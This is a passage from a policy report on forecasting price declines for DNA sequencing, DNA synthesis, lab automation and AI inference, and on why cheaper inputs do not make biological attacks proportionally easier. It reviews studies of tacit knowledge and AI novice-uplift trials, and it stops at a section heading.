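Farmer and Lafond found that, across their 53 technologies, costs that fell faster were also more volatile, as solar panels and DNA sequencing illustrate. A straight line fit the relation well, with volatility equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline. They knew of no reason to expect this beforehand. Two possible explanations are that investors in technology have to accept more risk for a chance of faster progress, and that fast improvement amplifies ordinary fluctuations.

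Inputs whose prices fall fastest could make a capability threshold go out of date soonest, and their future prices tend to be the hardest to predict. Transistors are an exception. Their prices also fell very quickly, but with much less volatility than DNA sequencing prices.

The table applies the simple formula to all three technologies. The last column divides one standard deviation by the yearly drift to convert the cost error into years ahead of or behind the trend.

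| Technology | Yearly drift | Volatility | Observations | Five-year forecast | Range of one standard deviation | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 13 | 67-fold fall | 7-fold to 600-fold | 2.6 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 38 | 12-fold fall | 7-fold to 22-fold | 1.1 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 34 | 1.6-fold fall | 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold | 3.6 |

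The error for DNA sequencing is no longer the largest when errors are measured in years. Solar prices change so slowly that even a small error in the forecast price means an error of years in the timing. A developer may therefore get a more useful answer by asking roughly when a price will fall to a chosen level than by asking what the price will be in a given year. But an error of 2.6 years is still long compared with the interval between new AI models, and tightening a threshold a few years early or late could mean doing so at a price many times too high or too low.

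### Sudden changes in the trend

The sequencing cost record contains a structural break, or abrupt change. NHGRI states that its figures up to October 2007 come from machines using the older Sanger method, and that those from January 2008 come from second-generation machines. The cost of a genome fell about 21-fold in the year to October 2008.

A forecaster in October 2007 would have seen no sign of this in the figures. The cost had fallen by about 35% a year since 2001, with a volatility of only 0.18. Applied to those six yearly changes, the simple formula gives a forecast of about a 9-fold fall by October 2012, with a one-standard-deviation range of 5-fold to 15-fold. The recorded fall was about 1,080-fold. A developer relying on that forecast would have left its threshold much too loose.

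The forecasts from 2007 and 2013 failed for related reasons. The 2007 forecast had far too narrow a margin of error because sequencing costs had fallen steadily until then. By 2013, the record included a few years of exceptionally fast decline, which raised the estimated drift, so the forecast extended a pace that had lasted only briefly. The estimated drift in Farmer and Lafond's model depends only on the first and last costs in the record, so it can't show that most of the fall took place within a few years in the middle.

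Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, but their data contain several, so the errors they measured include the effects of those breaks. They concluded that breaks are not large and common enough to make forecasting useless. That seems fair for the 53 technologies together, but it is less reassuring to someone who depends on only one or two of them.

Breaks affect Wright's law too. Terzi and Nicoli found that launch costs had fallen by 21% per doubling of the total payload sent to orbit since 1960, but by 17% during the Cold War and 44% afterwards. A statistical test placed an acceleration in 2010, the year SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket first flew. When they fitted the curve to data up to 2015 and forecast the next ten years, their method tended to underestimate the fall in cost. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve* (2015) found that the curve steepened for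 five of eight energy-related technologies, and linked this in part to government programmes that promoted the products.

A forecaster can drop the years before a suspected break, but then has fewer years from which to estimate the drift. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, using more years generally reduced the error, at least up to the 16 yearly changes they examined most closely. Discarding old data is therefore worthwhile only with good evidence that the process has changed, such as the arrival of a new kind of machine.

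### Short and selective records

Many of the records in these studies have only 10 to 20 yearly observations, too few to estimate autocorrelation reliably for each technology, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all of them. The value that best matched the forecast errors was 0.63, while the average of the separate estimates was about 0.25. They acknowledge that the true value probably varies between technologies. The sequencing range of 4-fold to 1,200-fold depends on the 0.63 value.

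Wright's law can also give misleading estimates when the record is short and production grows slowly. Lafond and colleagues had nine years of data for isopropyl alcohol, an industrial solvent, during which cumulative production rose by only about a fifth. Their estimate implies a 69% fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative production. The data did not cover a doubling, which would have taken about 30 years at that rate. The cost may have fallen for reasons unrelated to production, but the formula attributes the whole fall to the small increase in production.

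Researchers also rarely know how much a manufacturer or industry produced before records begin. Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing amount by assuming that earlier production grew at the same rate as later production. They describe this method as largely untested, although it made little difference for solar panels.

The choice of technologies may make the results look better than they should. All three hindcasting studies used whatever data were available, many of them from published experience curves, and people are more likely to publish a curve when a cost falls neatly. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Their results therefore apply to technologies already known to have improved. Someone forecasting the price of laboratory automation can't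 be sure that it will keep falling.

Nuclear power also shows that accumulated experience doesn't guarantee lower costs. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) recommends studying what drives a technology's costs before choosing an experience curve for it. One uncertainty is whether experience with one version of a technology carries over to others. If it doesn't, using the industry's total output will overstate how much any one version has benefited from experience.

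### What causes the fall

Wright's law describes a relation between cost and cumulative production, but doesn't prove that making more units reduces the cost. Lower costs can also increase production, because customers buy more when prices fall. Suppose that a machine becomes 10% cheaper every year only because its computer chips get cheaper, and that sales grow at a steady rate in response. A chart of the machine's cost against cumulative production would look like a perfect experience curve, even though making more machines hadn't reduced the cost. Subsidizing extra production would therefore not make the machines cheaper to make.

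Research can mislead in a similar way. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that a curve based on production alone credits production with all the savings from research and development. Adding research spending as a second factor could help separate the effects of production and research. But production and research spending often grow together and the records are short, so more complicated formulas may forecast worse, as Nagy and colleagues found.

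Terzi and Nicoli could separate some of the causes because they had data on more than 4,400 launches. Within a rocket family, each doubling of total payload reduced the cost by only about 6%, compared with 21% for the industry as a whole. Since 1995, the industry has saved more by moving payloads to cheaper rockets than by getting better at building the same ones. Before 1995, costs within families rose, so the move to cheaper families accounted for the industry's entire fall in costs.

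The cause of falling costs matters less if conditions continue as before, because Wright's law and the exponential trend both only extend an existing pattern. It matters a great deal if someone uses Wright's law to estimate how much a surge in demand for synthetic DNA would reduce its price. Wright's law has its greatest advantage over the exponential trend in cases like this, but the evidence for it is also weakest there.

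### Cost or price

Wright's law concerns the cost of making something, but the available records are often of prices. Lafond and colleagues would have preferred cost data and used prices where they had to. Prices and costs can move differently. A company might sell below cost to win customers or, if it has no serious competitors, keep its price steady while its costs fall. When a competitor arrives, the price record could then show a sudden drop, even if costs had been falling gradually for years.

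For capability thresholds, price is usually more relevant than production cost, because it determines who can afford a product or service. The sequencing figures are production costs at a small number of large centres. They include labour, materials, overheads and the cost of the machines spread over three years. NHGRI says they exclude quality checks, the management of individual projects and most of the analysis after sequencing. An outside customer could need any of these and would normally pay the supplier's profit as well. Even an accurate forecast of the NHGRI figure would therefore not show what that customer will pay, unless the excluded costs and the profit margin fell at the same rate.

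## Price records for DNA sequencing, DNA synthesis, laboratory automation and AI

A forecaster needs prices for the same product over many years to fit Wright's law or an exponential trend. DNA sequencing has the best record, but it ended in 2022. One man compiled most of the DNA synthesis record, which has long gaps, and laboratory automation has no usable record. AI prices have fallen faster than the others, but the data go back only a few years and estimates of how fast they have fallen differ greatly.

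These are market-wide figures for ordinary research products and services. Whether they limit what an attacker can do is a separate question.

### DNA sequencing

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) began collecting costs from the sequencing centres it funded in 2001 to judge which projects it could afford. Its basic measure is the cost of a megabase, or a million letters, of raw DNA sequence. According to *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, this cost fell roughly 900,000-fold, from $5,292 in September 2001 to $0.006 in May 2022.

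NHGRI calculates the better-known cost per genome from the same data. It multiplies the cost per megabase by the length of a human genome, 3,000 megabases, and by the coverage, which is the average number of times a machine has to read each stretch of DNA to give a usable result. NHGRI assumed a coverage of 6 until 2007, but 30 from April 2008, because the newer machines read shorter fragments. As a result, in the year to October 2008, the cost per megabase fell 104-fold, but the cost per genome fell only 21-fold.

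The table divides the series where its pace changed. The last column compares cost with the same centres' cumulative output, which NHGRI also published.

| Period | Cost per megabase | Average fall | Fall per doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $5,292 to $397 | 35% a year | 40% |
| October 2007 to April 2012 | $397 to $0.07 | 85% a year | 57% |
| April 2012 to April 2015 | $0.07 to $0.05 | 11% a year | 19% |
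| April 2015 to October 2015 | $0.05 to $0.014 | About 70% in six months | About 85% |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $0.014 to $0.006 | 12% a year | 27% |

On a logarithmic scale, almost two-thirds of the entire fall happened in the four and a half years after October 2007, when the centres switched to second-generation machines. The smaller break in 2015 came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which ran many instruments in parallel. It used largely the same chemistry as before, so a forecaster watching only for new chemistry would have missed the break.

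At the start of 2013, NHGRI stopped collecting figures for two rival types of machine because Illumina machines had come to dominate the centres' output. From then on, the series mostly tracked the cost of sequencing on Illumina machines. Weak competition may help to explain why costs fell slowly in the years before and after the 2015 break, although the cost data can't establish that.

NHGRI's output figures, which Lafond and colleagues did not have, make a rough experience curve possible, but the curve has the same breaks as the yearly trend. The fall in cost per doubling of output ranges from 19% to about 85%. The highest figure is an extrapolation, since output rose by less than 60% in the six months it covers. It is also unclear whether rising output lowered costs or falling costs raised output, because the centres worked to a budget and could sequence more for the same money whenever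 the cost fell.

The published costs per genome also appear to contain a copying error. From May 2016, they don't match the megabase costs for the same dates and seem to be three rows out of place. This would explain why the listed cost of a genome jumps from $1,245 to $4,046 in May 2016 while the cost of a megabase barely changes. The megabase figures imply that a genome cost about $1,350 in November 2018, not the listed $1,232, so the 2013 forecast missed by slightly more than the genome column suggests.

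### Sequencing prices since 2022

NHGRI's sequencing cost series stops in May 2022. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, which republishes it, had no newer figures in November 2026. Wetterstrand and LoTempio think a single curve is unlikely to replace it, because competing machines now produce data that differ in length, accuracy and use.

Manufacturers' list prices are the main substitute. Biocompare, a website about laboratory products, gives $200 per genome for Illumina's NovaSeq X. It reports that Illumina's rival Ultima promised $100 in 2022 and reached $80 in 2025. In October 2026, Ultima announced an upgrade "enabling the $60 genome" (Ultima Genomics, 2026). Machines that read longer fragments, such as PacBio's, cost more to use. PacBio's price per genome has fallen from about $1,000 to about $500, and the company expects to reach $350.

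A list price depends heavily on its assumptions. In June, Roche (2026) launched a competing machine, AXELIOS 1, for which it had earlier announced a price of $150 per genome. According to the blog post *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026), this is the $2,400 price of a run divided by 16 genomes, and it assumes that the laboratory can use each sensor chip 20 times. The post also cites an estimate that the machine could produce a genome for $30 by reading one strand of each DNA molecule instead of both. A forecaster would have to decide whether to treat the $30 and $150 genomes as the same product.

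These prices also leave out much of what NHGRI counted. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* explains that the "$1,000 genome" covered only the chemicals used in sequencing, not labour, sample preparation, data analysis or the instrument. *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform* gives a price of $689,000 for an instrument advertised at $100 per genome.

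Combining NHGRI's costs with Ultima's prices in one series would create a false trend. NHGRI's cost per megabase implies about $540 per genome in May 2022. Adding Ultima's $60 as the figure for October 2026 would make the cost seem to have fallen by 39% a year. Ultima's prices fell by only about 11% a year over roughly the same period, close to the rate in the last six years of NHGRI's data. Three prices from one company are too few to show that this rate is typical.

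### DNA synthesis

Sequencing reads DNA and synthesis writes it. Robert Carlson, then a research fellow at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, began gathering data on both in 2000 and published his first charts in 2003. He phoned people in the industry for estimates and searched journals and technical notes for figures. The Economist and others call the results Carlson curves. Carlson has said he would be "perfectly delighted" if someone with more resources built a better data set.

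Carlson's charts include prices for two kinds of synthetic DNA, in dollars per base, or letter. Oligonucleotides, or oligos, are short single strands. Synthetic genes are much longer, and suppliers assemble them from oligos.

| Year | Short strands, per base | Genes, per base |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $0.15 | $4.00 |
| 2006 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 2009 | $0.08 | $0.39 |
| 2014 | $0.06 | $0.15 |
| 2016 | $0.05 | $0.03 |
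| 2017 | $0.05 | $0.02 |

The price of short strands of synthetic DNA halved between 2006 and 2017, a fall of about 6% a year. Gene prices fell much faster, by an average of 33% a year between 1999, when a base cost $25, and 2017. They fell by 39% a year until 2007, by 17% a year between 2009 and 2014, and then by 80% in total over the next two years.

Carlson's *On DNA and Transistors* and an earlier post attribute the slow years largely to weak competition. Synthetic DNA had become a commodity, and suppliers made it with chemistry several decades old, which limited how far the price could fall. The market was also small. A prospectus from GenScript, a large supplier, put worldwide sales of synthetic genes at $137 million in 2014. Carlson had estimated about $350 million.

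Carlson also explains why DNA may not follow the path of transistors. When transistors get cheaper, manufacturers put more of them into each device, so chip makers can sell far more and keep investing. A company that makes a product with engineered microbes needs to buy the final DNA sequence only once, because the microbes copy it as they grow, so lower prices bring in fewer extra orders for DNA than for transistors. He estimates that the amount of DNA sold had grown only about as fast as the price fell, leaving the industry's revenue roughly flat for a decade.

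The production data needed for Wright's law are weak too. Carlson divided sales by price to estimate that suppliers shipped about a billion bases of synthetic genes in 2014, but his two figures for sales differ by a factor of 2.5. The price was also ambiguous. GenScript reported $0.34 per base pair, which Carlson halved to $0.17 per base because he assumed it counted both strands of the DNA.

Carlson knew the market well but still found it hard to predict when prices would change. In about 2013, he expected two new competitors to bring substantially lower gene prices within a year if their technology worked. In his table, the price fell from 20 cents to 15 cents between 2012 and 2014, no faster than before. In about 2016, he wrote that gene prices were falling by only about 5% a year, but his later table shows that they were dropping steeply at the time.

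A change in manufacturing probably explains the steep drop. Suppliers used to build most genes from oligos made in large volumes on columns. They can now use oligos made in very small volumes on arrays, according to Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025). By 2016, a base in a finished gene cost less than a base in a column-made oligo, which would be hard to explain if suppliers were still assembling genes from those oligos.

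The price of array-made strands is now the more relevant one, but its record is the poorest. Carlson gives only a claimed range, from $0.00001 to $0.001 per base, and warns that the data are hard to pin down. The top of the range is 100 times the bottom, a drop that would take more than 11 years at the average rate at which gene prices have fallen. A forecaster who started from the wrong end of the range could therefore be a decade off even with the right trend.

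### Synthesis prices below cost

Carlson warns that suppliers have often sold DNA for less than it cost to make, and some went bankrupt as a result. Others accept losses on synthesis to attract customers for their other services, or to keep a factory large enough for their own projects. He therefore expects prices to rise occasionally, when suppliers can no longer afford the losses or when competitors disappear.

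Data on the performance of synthesis machines could help separate such price changes from technical progress. Carlson tracked how many bases one person could write in a day with commercially available instruments. The figure rose from about 15,000 in 1997 to 2.5 million in 2007, when his series ends. Most newer machines belong to companies that sell DNA and don't disclose how well the machines perform. In 2025, Carlson reported that nobody had released a new synthesis instrument or relevant performance figures since 2008, although he had acknowledged in an earlier post that some newer machines might be on sale. He is sure that productivity has increased substantially, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

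Carlson's gene prices could still support a rough forecast from 2017. The 14 observations cover 18 years, and the simple error formula gives a 7-fold fall over the next five years, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 4-fold to 15-fold. That range does not account for errors in the recorded prices, which come from an informal survey. In 2014, extending the trend of the previous five years would have given a 2017 price of about 8 cents, four times the 2 cents in Carlson's table.

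Carlson's table also includes sequencing, but he rightly recommends using NHGRI's data instead. His table shows the price of sequencing falling a thousandfold between 2014 and 2015, while NHGRI's data show the cost falling about fourfold.

### Laboratory automation

There appears to be no public yearly price series for laboratory robots or for remote laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiments. Without a series long enough to fit a curve, a forecaster can't estimate the yearly price trend or its volatility and has to rely on judgement.

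The most detailed recent figures come from a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated laboratory in Boston. They connected the AI model GPT-5 to the laboratory and used it to look for a cheaper way to make protein without living cells. In each of six rounds, GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the machines tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six months, the best mixture produced a standard fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram. This was 40% below the lowest previously published cost, $698, according to Smith, Wong and colleagues in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

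The $422 in that result covers the ingredients but not the robots, staff, building or use of GPT-5, so it doesn't measure the price of automation. Smith and colleagues used the earlier study's ingredient prices wherever it listed them, so the saving doesn't reflect cheaper supplies. About half the saving came from a less expensive mixture and half from a 27% higher yield. People also contributed by improving the DNA template and the cell extract between rounds.

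The headline cost is for reactions in small tubes, not in the compact plates used for most of the automated testing. In those plates, the cheapest mixture yielded less than a tenth as much protein per litre, so a gram would have cost about ten times as much. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the project covered only one protein and one production system, and that people still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures. The project shows that an AI-run laboratory can quickly reduce the cost of a task, but a single before-and-after comparison isn't enough to calculate a yearly rate of decline.

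Ginkgo's account of its own costs suggests that a price series for robots might not be very informative. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* summarises an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly. It says the company is moving from spending 95% of its costs on overhead, such as people, space and equipment, to spending 90% on reagents, the chemicals and biological materials that experiments use up, and that this provides ten times as much data per dollar. These are a company's claims about its own product, without dates or prices. A Ginkgo founder quoted by SynBioBeta, an industry news site, also expects supplies to make up most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories.

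If Ginkgo is right, the cost of an automated experiment will increasingly depend on the price of supplies, including synthetic DNA. A forecaster would then need to know which supplies a typical experiment uses and how their prices have changed, and there is no public data series on that either.

Labour time might be easier to track. According to Carlson, Ultima's UG 100 can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year, and a person needs only about an hour to start a run. A machine like this can greatly reduce the labour a task requires even if the machine never gets cheaper. But a figure for one sequencing machine doesn't show how fast the rest of the laboratory is changing.

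### AI assistance

Providers usually charge for AI models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. A forecaster can track the price of a token or the price of a given level of performance. The second matches a capability threshold more closely, because a threshold describes a fixed ability.

Epoch AI, a research group, has measured how fast the price of reaching a given score falls on six benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. It takes the score of an older model, such as GPT-4, and looks for cheaper models that match or exceed it. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all benchmarks and scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent in the data, which end in February 2025, and Epoch AI is less sure that those will continue.

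The 40-fold figure comes from only six models released over 21 months. The first, GPT-4, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and the last, Phi 4, cost $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices alone imply a fall of about 26-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate is higher because it uses a fitted line, which starts above GPT-4's price and ends below Phi 4's.

The wide range of rates makes less difference to timing than to price. The price of a given performance level falls by 99% in about 25 months at 9-fold a year, and in about eight months at 900-fold a year. As long as the pace stays within that range, a developer could expect help that is expensive today to be cheap within about two years, even without knowing the exact rate.

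Token prices can still mislead about the cost of a task, because some models use many more tokens than others to answer the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead collected the prices of running whole benchmarks. They also found that the price of a given level of performance fell very rapidly in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They cite another study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold a year on a harder one.

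*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by tier and reports much slower price declines. From 2020 to 2026, the price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, falls of 47% and 36% a year. These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's because the models in each tier keep improving. A customer who always buys a mid-tier model pays somewhat less each year for a much better model, but can switch to a far cheaper one if the performance of 2023 is enough.

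Most of the fall in the price of fixed performance comes from switching to newer models. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes that companies tend to leave the prices of their older models unchanged. It also finds that prices fell more slowly and more evenly among openly licensed models than across the whole market, and suggests that cheap open models may have pushed down the prices of later proprietary ones. If so, some of the decline reflects competition, which can't keep prices below cost indefinitely.

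Cheaper computing explains only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, equivalent to a 33% yearly fall in the cost of a fixed amount of computing. Growth was close to zero until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

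The greatest difficulty with a new threshold is that an ability has no price history until a model first has it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that new and harder tasks can be expensive at first, but that the price of a given capability then falls fast. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must estimate how quickly the price will fall by looking at easier tasks. The benchmarks also measure general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and the price of useful help with a dangerous task could fall at a different pace.

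### How useful each series is for forecasting

The ratings below show how useful each series is for forecasting the price itself. They reflect how long the series is, whether its unit stays the same, how steadily the price has fallen and whether anyone still updates the series. None is rated "good". Short DNA strands made on columns have the steadiest record, but their price has become less informative now that suppliers can build genes from strands made on arrays.

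| Series | Years | Pace of the fall | Main weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing cost per megabase (NHGRI) | 2001–2022 | 11% to 85% a year, with a sudden drop in 2015 | Two breaks; no new data | Fair for testing methods, poor for new forecasts |
| Sequencing list price per genome (Ultima Genomics) | 2022–2026 | About 11% a year | Three prices from one company | Poor |
| Column-made short strands, per base (Carlson) | 1995–2017 | 12% a year | Informal survey; less relevant than before | Fair |
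| Genes, per base (Carlson) | 1999–2017 | 33% a year | Sudden drop after 2014; sales below cost | Poor to fair |
| Array-made short strands, per base (Carlson) | 2025 only | Unknown | A hundredfold range instead of a price | Unusable |
| Laboratory robots and remote laboratories | None | Unknown | No series | Unusable |
| AI at a fixed level of performance (Epoch AI) | 2021–2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold a year | Short; pace depends on the benchmark | Poor for price, fair for timing over a year or two |
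| AI tokens by tier of model (Du) | 2020–2026 | 36% to 47% a year | Models in each tier keep improving | Poor for a fixed ability |
| AI chips, cost of a fixed amount of computing (Epoch AI) | 2023–2026 | 33% a year | Short; moves in jumps | Poor |

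## Why cheaper inputs do not make attacks easier in proportion

A developer couldn't calculate how much easier attacks had become from synthetic DNA prices alone, even with a perfect record of them. DNA is one input among many, and some of the others, such as practical skill or a team that works well together, have no list price. An attack can therefore remain almost as difficult after a steep fall in price, or become much easier without any price changing.

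### One input among many

Suppose an amateur film has a budget of $10,000, including $1,000 for the camera. If the price of the camera falls a hundredfold, to $10, the film costs $9,010, or about 10% less. Even a free camera would save only 10%.

In general, if an input makes up a share s of the total cost and its price falls k-fold, the new total as a fraction of the old one is

1 − s × (1 − 1/k)

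When s is 0.1 and k is 100, this is 0.901. Computer engineers apply the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to programs in which they can speed up only one part.

Most of the saving comes early. The first tenfold fall in the camera's price saves $900, the second saves $90 and the third saves $9. The price could keep falling exponentially for decades, but each further fall would save almost nothing. A rule that made a capability threshold stricter in proportion to the fall in price would soon make it far too strict, unless that input dominated the total cost.

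The formula gives a minimum saving because it assumes that people keep working the same way. If digital storage costs almost nothing, a beginner can shoot a scene fifty times instead of learning to get it right the first time. The cheap storage then replaces some skill, so the film becomes easier to make by more than the 10% saved in the budget. The number of people who can afford to make a film may also rise by more than 10%, if many people previously had almost enough money.

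### The last bottleneck

A project's total cost is the sum of the costs of its stages, but when every stage has to work, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage. Suppose the film has five stages, and a beginner has a 90% chance of managing each of the first four but only a 1% chance of managing the last, editing. The chance of finishing the film is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.7%.

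| Change | Cost of the film | Chance of finishing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 0.7% |
| The camera gets a hundred times cheaper | $9,010 | 0.7% |
| One of the easy stages becomes certain to succeed | $10,000 | 0.7% |
| Better software raises the chance of editing successfully to 50% | $10,000 | 33% |

The better software makes success fifty times as likely. If the old version cost the same, a chart of prices would not show this change. Improving an easy stage can't have an effect this large, because a stage that already succeeds 90% of the time can only rise to 100%.

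If two stages, rather than one, each had a 1% chance of success, the software would still multiply the chance of finishing by fifty, but only from 0.007% to 0.4%. Most beginners would notice no difference until somebody solved the other hard stage too. The effect of a new tool depends on which obstacles remain, so a developer can't work it out by studying the tool alone.

Sometimes an obstacle disappears because somebody connects two existing products, even if neither has become cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents and specialised biological tools may together have abilities that are not readily apparent when testers evaluate either one alone.

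### Skill and organisation in past weapons programmes

The history of biological weapons suggests that materials were seldom the main obstacle. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that past state and non-state programmes struggled mostly with skill and organisation. She notes that since the 1980s people have expected one new technology after another to make expertise unnecessary.

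Her argument centres on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully put into words. One Soviet production plant received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, but took five years to produce it. The plant's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. The staff then spent three more years adapting the process to their site.

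Some of this knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise that a habit of theirs matters. Some belongs to a team and is largely lost when the team breaks up. A secret programme has particular trouble building either kind, because it usually starts with little expertise and its precautions against discovery make it harder for people to learn from each other.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes this barrier. A novice can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and even correct advice is only written instruction. New tools also require new forms of expertise to solve the problems they cause, according to a George Mason University (2024) summary of a podcast with her. Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, likewise holds that tacit knowledge was important in earlier weapons programmes. She regards AI as a possible but distant concern for bioweapons development.

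If they are right, the price records for DNA and laboratory machines cover inputs that rarely decided whether a programme succeeded. But the evidence comes from a small number of programmes, all from before modern AI, and the most detailed examples are of states trying to produce weapons on a military scale. A small group with a more modest aim might not need all the same skills.

CSIS draws the opposite lesson from history, where it sees a sign that the barriers have fallen. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,500 people and the Japanese one about 3,000, whereas a Japanese terrorist group in the 1990s had fewer than two dozen technical members. The group's attempts with biological weapons failed, however, so the comparison shows only that a small team will try. CSIS notes that the group completed many of the steps, which suggests that a small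 team can get some of the way.

### Learning, buying or borrowing skill

Tacit knowledge also varies in how long it takes to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, write that a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but object to treating the whole range as one barrier, because American universities alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

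Much of the disagreement is about which skills a harmful act would require. Jia and her colleagues think basic laboratory skills are enough for the simplest kinds of misuse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts the skills needed at every stage from idea to working weapon, and criticises other assessments for stopping at the early stages. Evidence that students learn laboratory work quickly supports the first position but doesn't refute the second, because a laboratory course doesn't teach anyone to run a long, secret project.

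People can also get results without learning how to produce them, by paying a contract laboratory whose employees already have the skills. As more work becomes available this way, prices become a better guide to difficulty, because customers can buy some of what used to take years of practice. The laboratory can also ask who the customer is and refuse the order, a safeguard that is absent when someone learns from a textbook.

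Automation moves skill from the user to the machine and the people who maintain it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Turner thinks such laboratories can reduce the practical expertise their users need. But people built this one, prepared and restocked its supplies, and dealt with some equipment failures. The published results don't show whether a novice could do dangerous work there or how much the laboratory would help them.

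An article from the University of Cambridge takes a position between the two camps, suggesting that AI may not transform the risk but could gradually lower the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. That is plausible, but the article doesn't say how fast this would happen, and no price series measures it. Researchers have tried to measure AI's effect directly by comparing people who were given it with people who were not.

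### Trials on paper and on screen

The early trials tested planning. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND had 36 experts, students and novices plan a hypothetical attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Users of one model scored slightly lower than people without AI, and users of the other slightly higher. The models sometimes refused to help, so the result reflected their safeguards as well as their abilities. They were also far weaker than today's models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

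A later trial, also conducted entirely on computers, found a large effect. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports on novices who worked through eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't using them as effectively as possible.

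A fourfold gain in accuracy on such problems would be alarming if answering them were the last obstacle to an attack. Researchers had to put novices in a laboratory to find out whether the gain carries over to physical work.

### The trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind at the time, which took place between June and August 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions, and the scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

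The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the much lower actual rates left the trial short of statistical power. A trial like this would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

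Other measures favoured the AI group. Its members had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true figure under their model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. For the models and users of mid-2025, a modest benefit is therefore likely, a small disadvantage is possible, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely.

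This is probably the unnamed laboratory trial whose results Anthropic called ambiguous in February 2026. Anthropic is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, which was funding a large laboratory study with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Active Site lists both the Forum and Sentinel Bio among its supporters.

The trial by Hong and colleagues also bears on input prices, although it wasn't designed to test them. Participants had free use of a fully equipped laboratory and free materials, yet about 94% of them failed to complete the core tasks. The price of supplies was not the main obstacle for a novice working alone for eight weeks.

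Free supplies might matter more to someone with greater skill or more time. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where money probably matters most. The result therefore shows that cheap inputs are not enough for most novices, but it does not rule out that expensive inputs stop some people.

### Why the same people succeed

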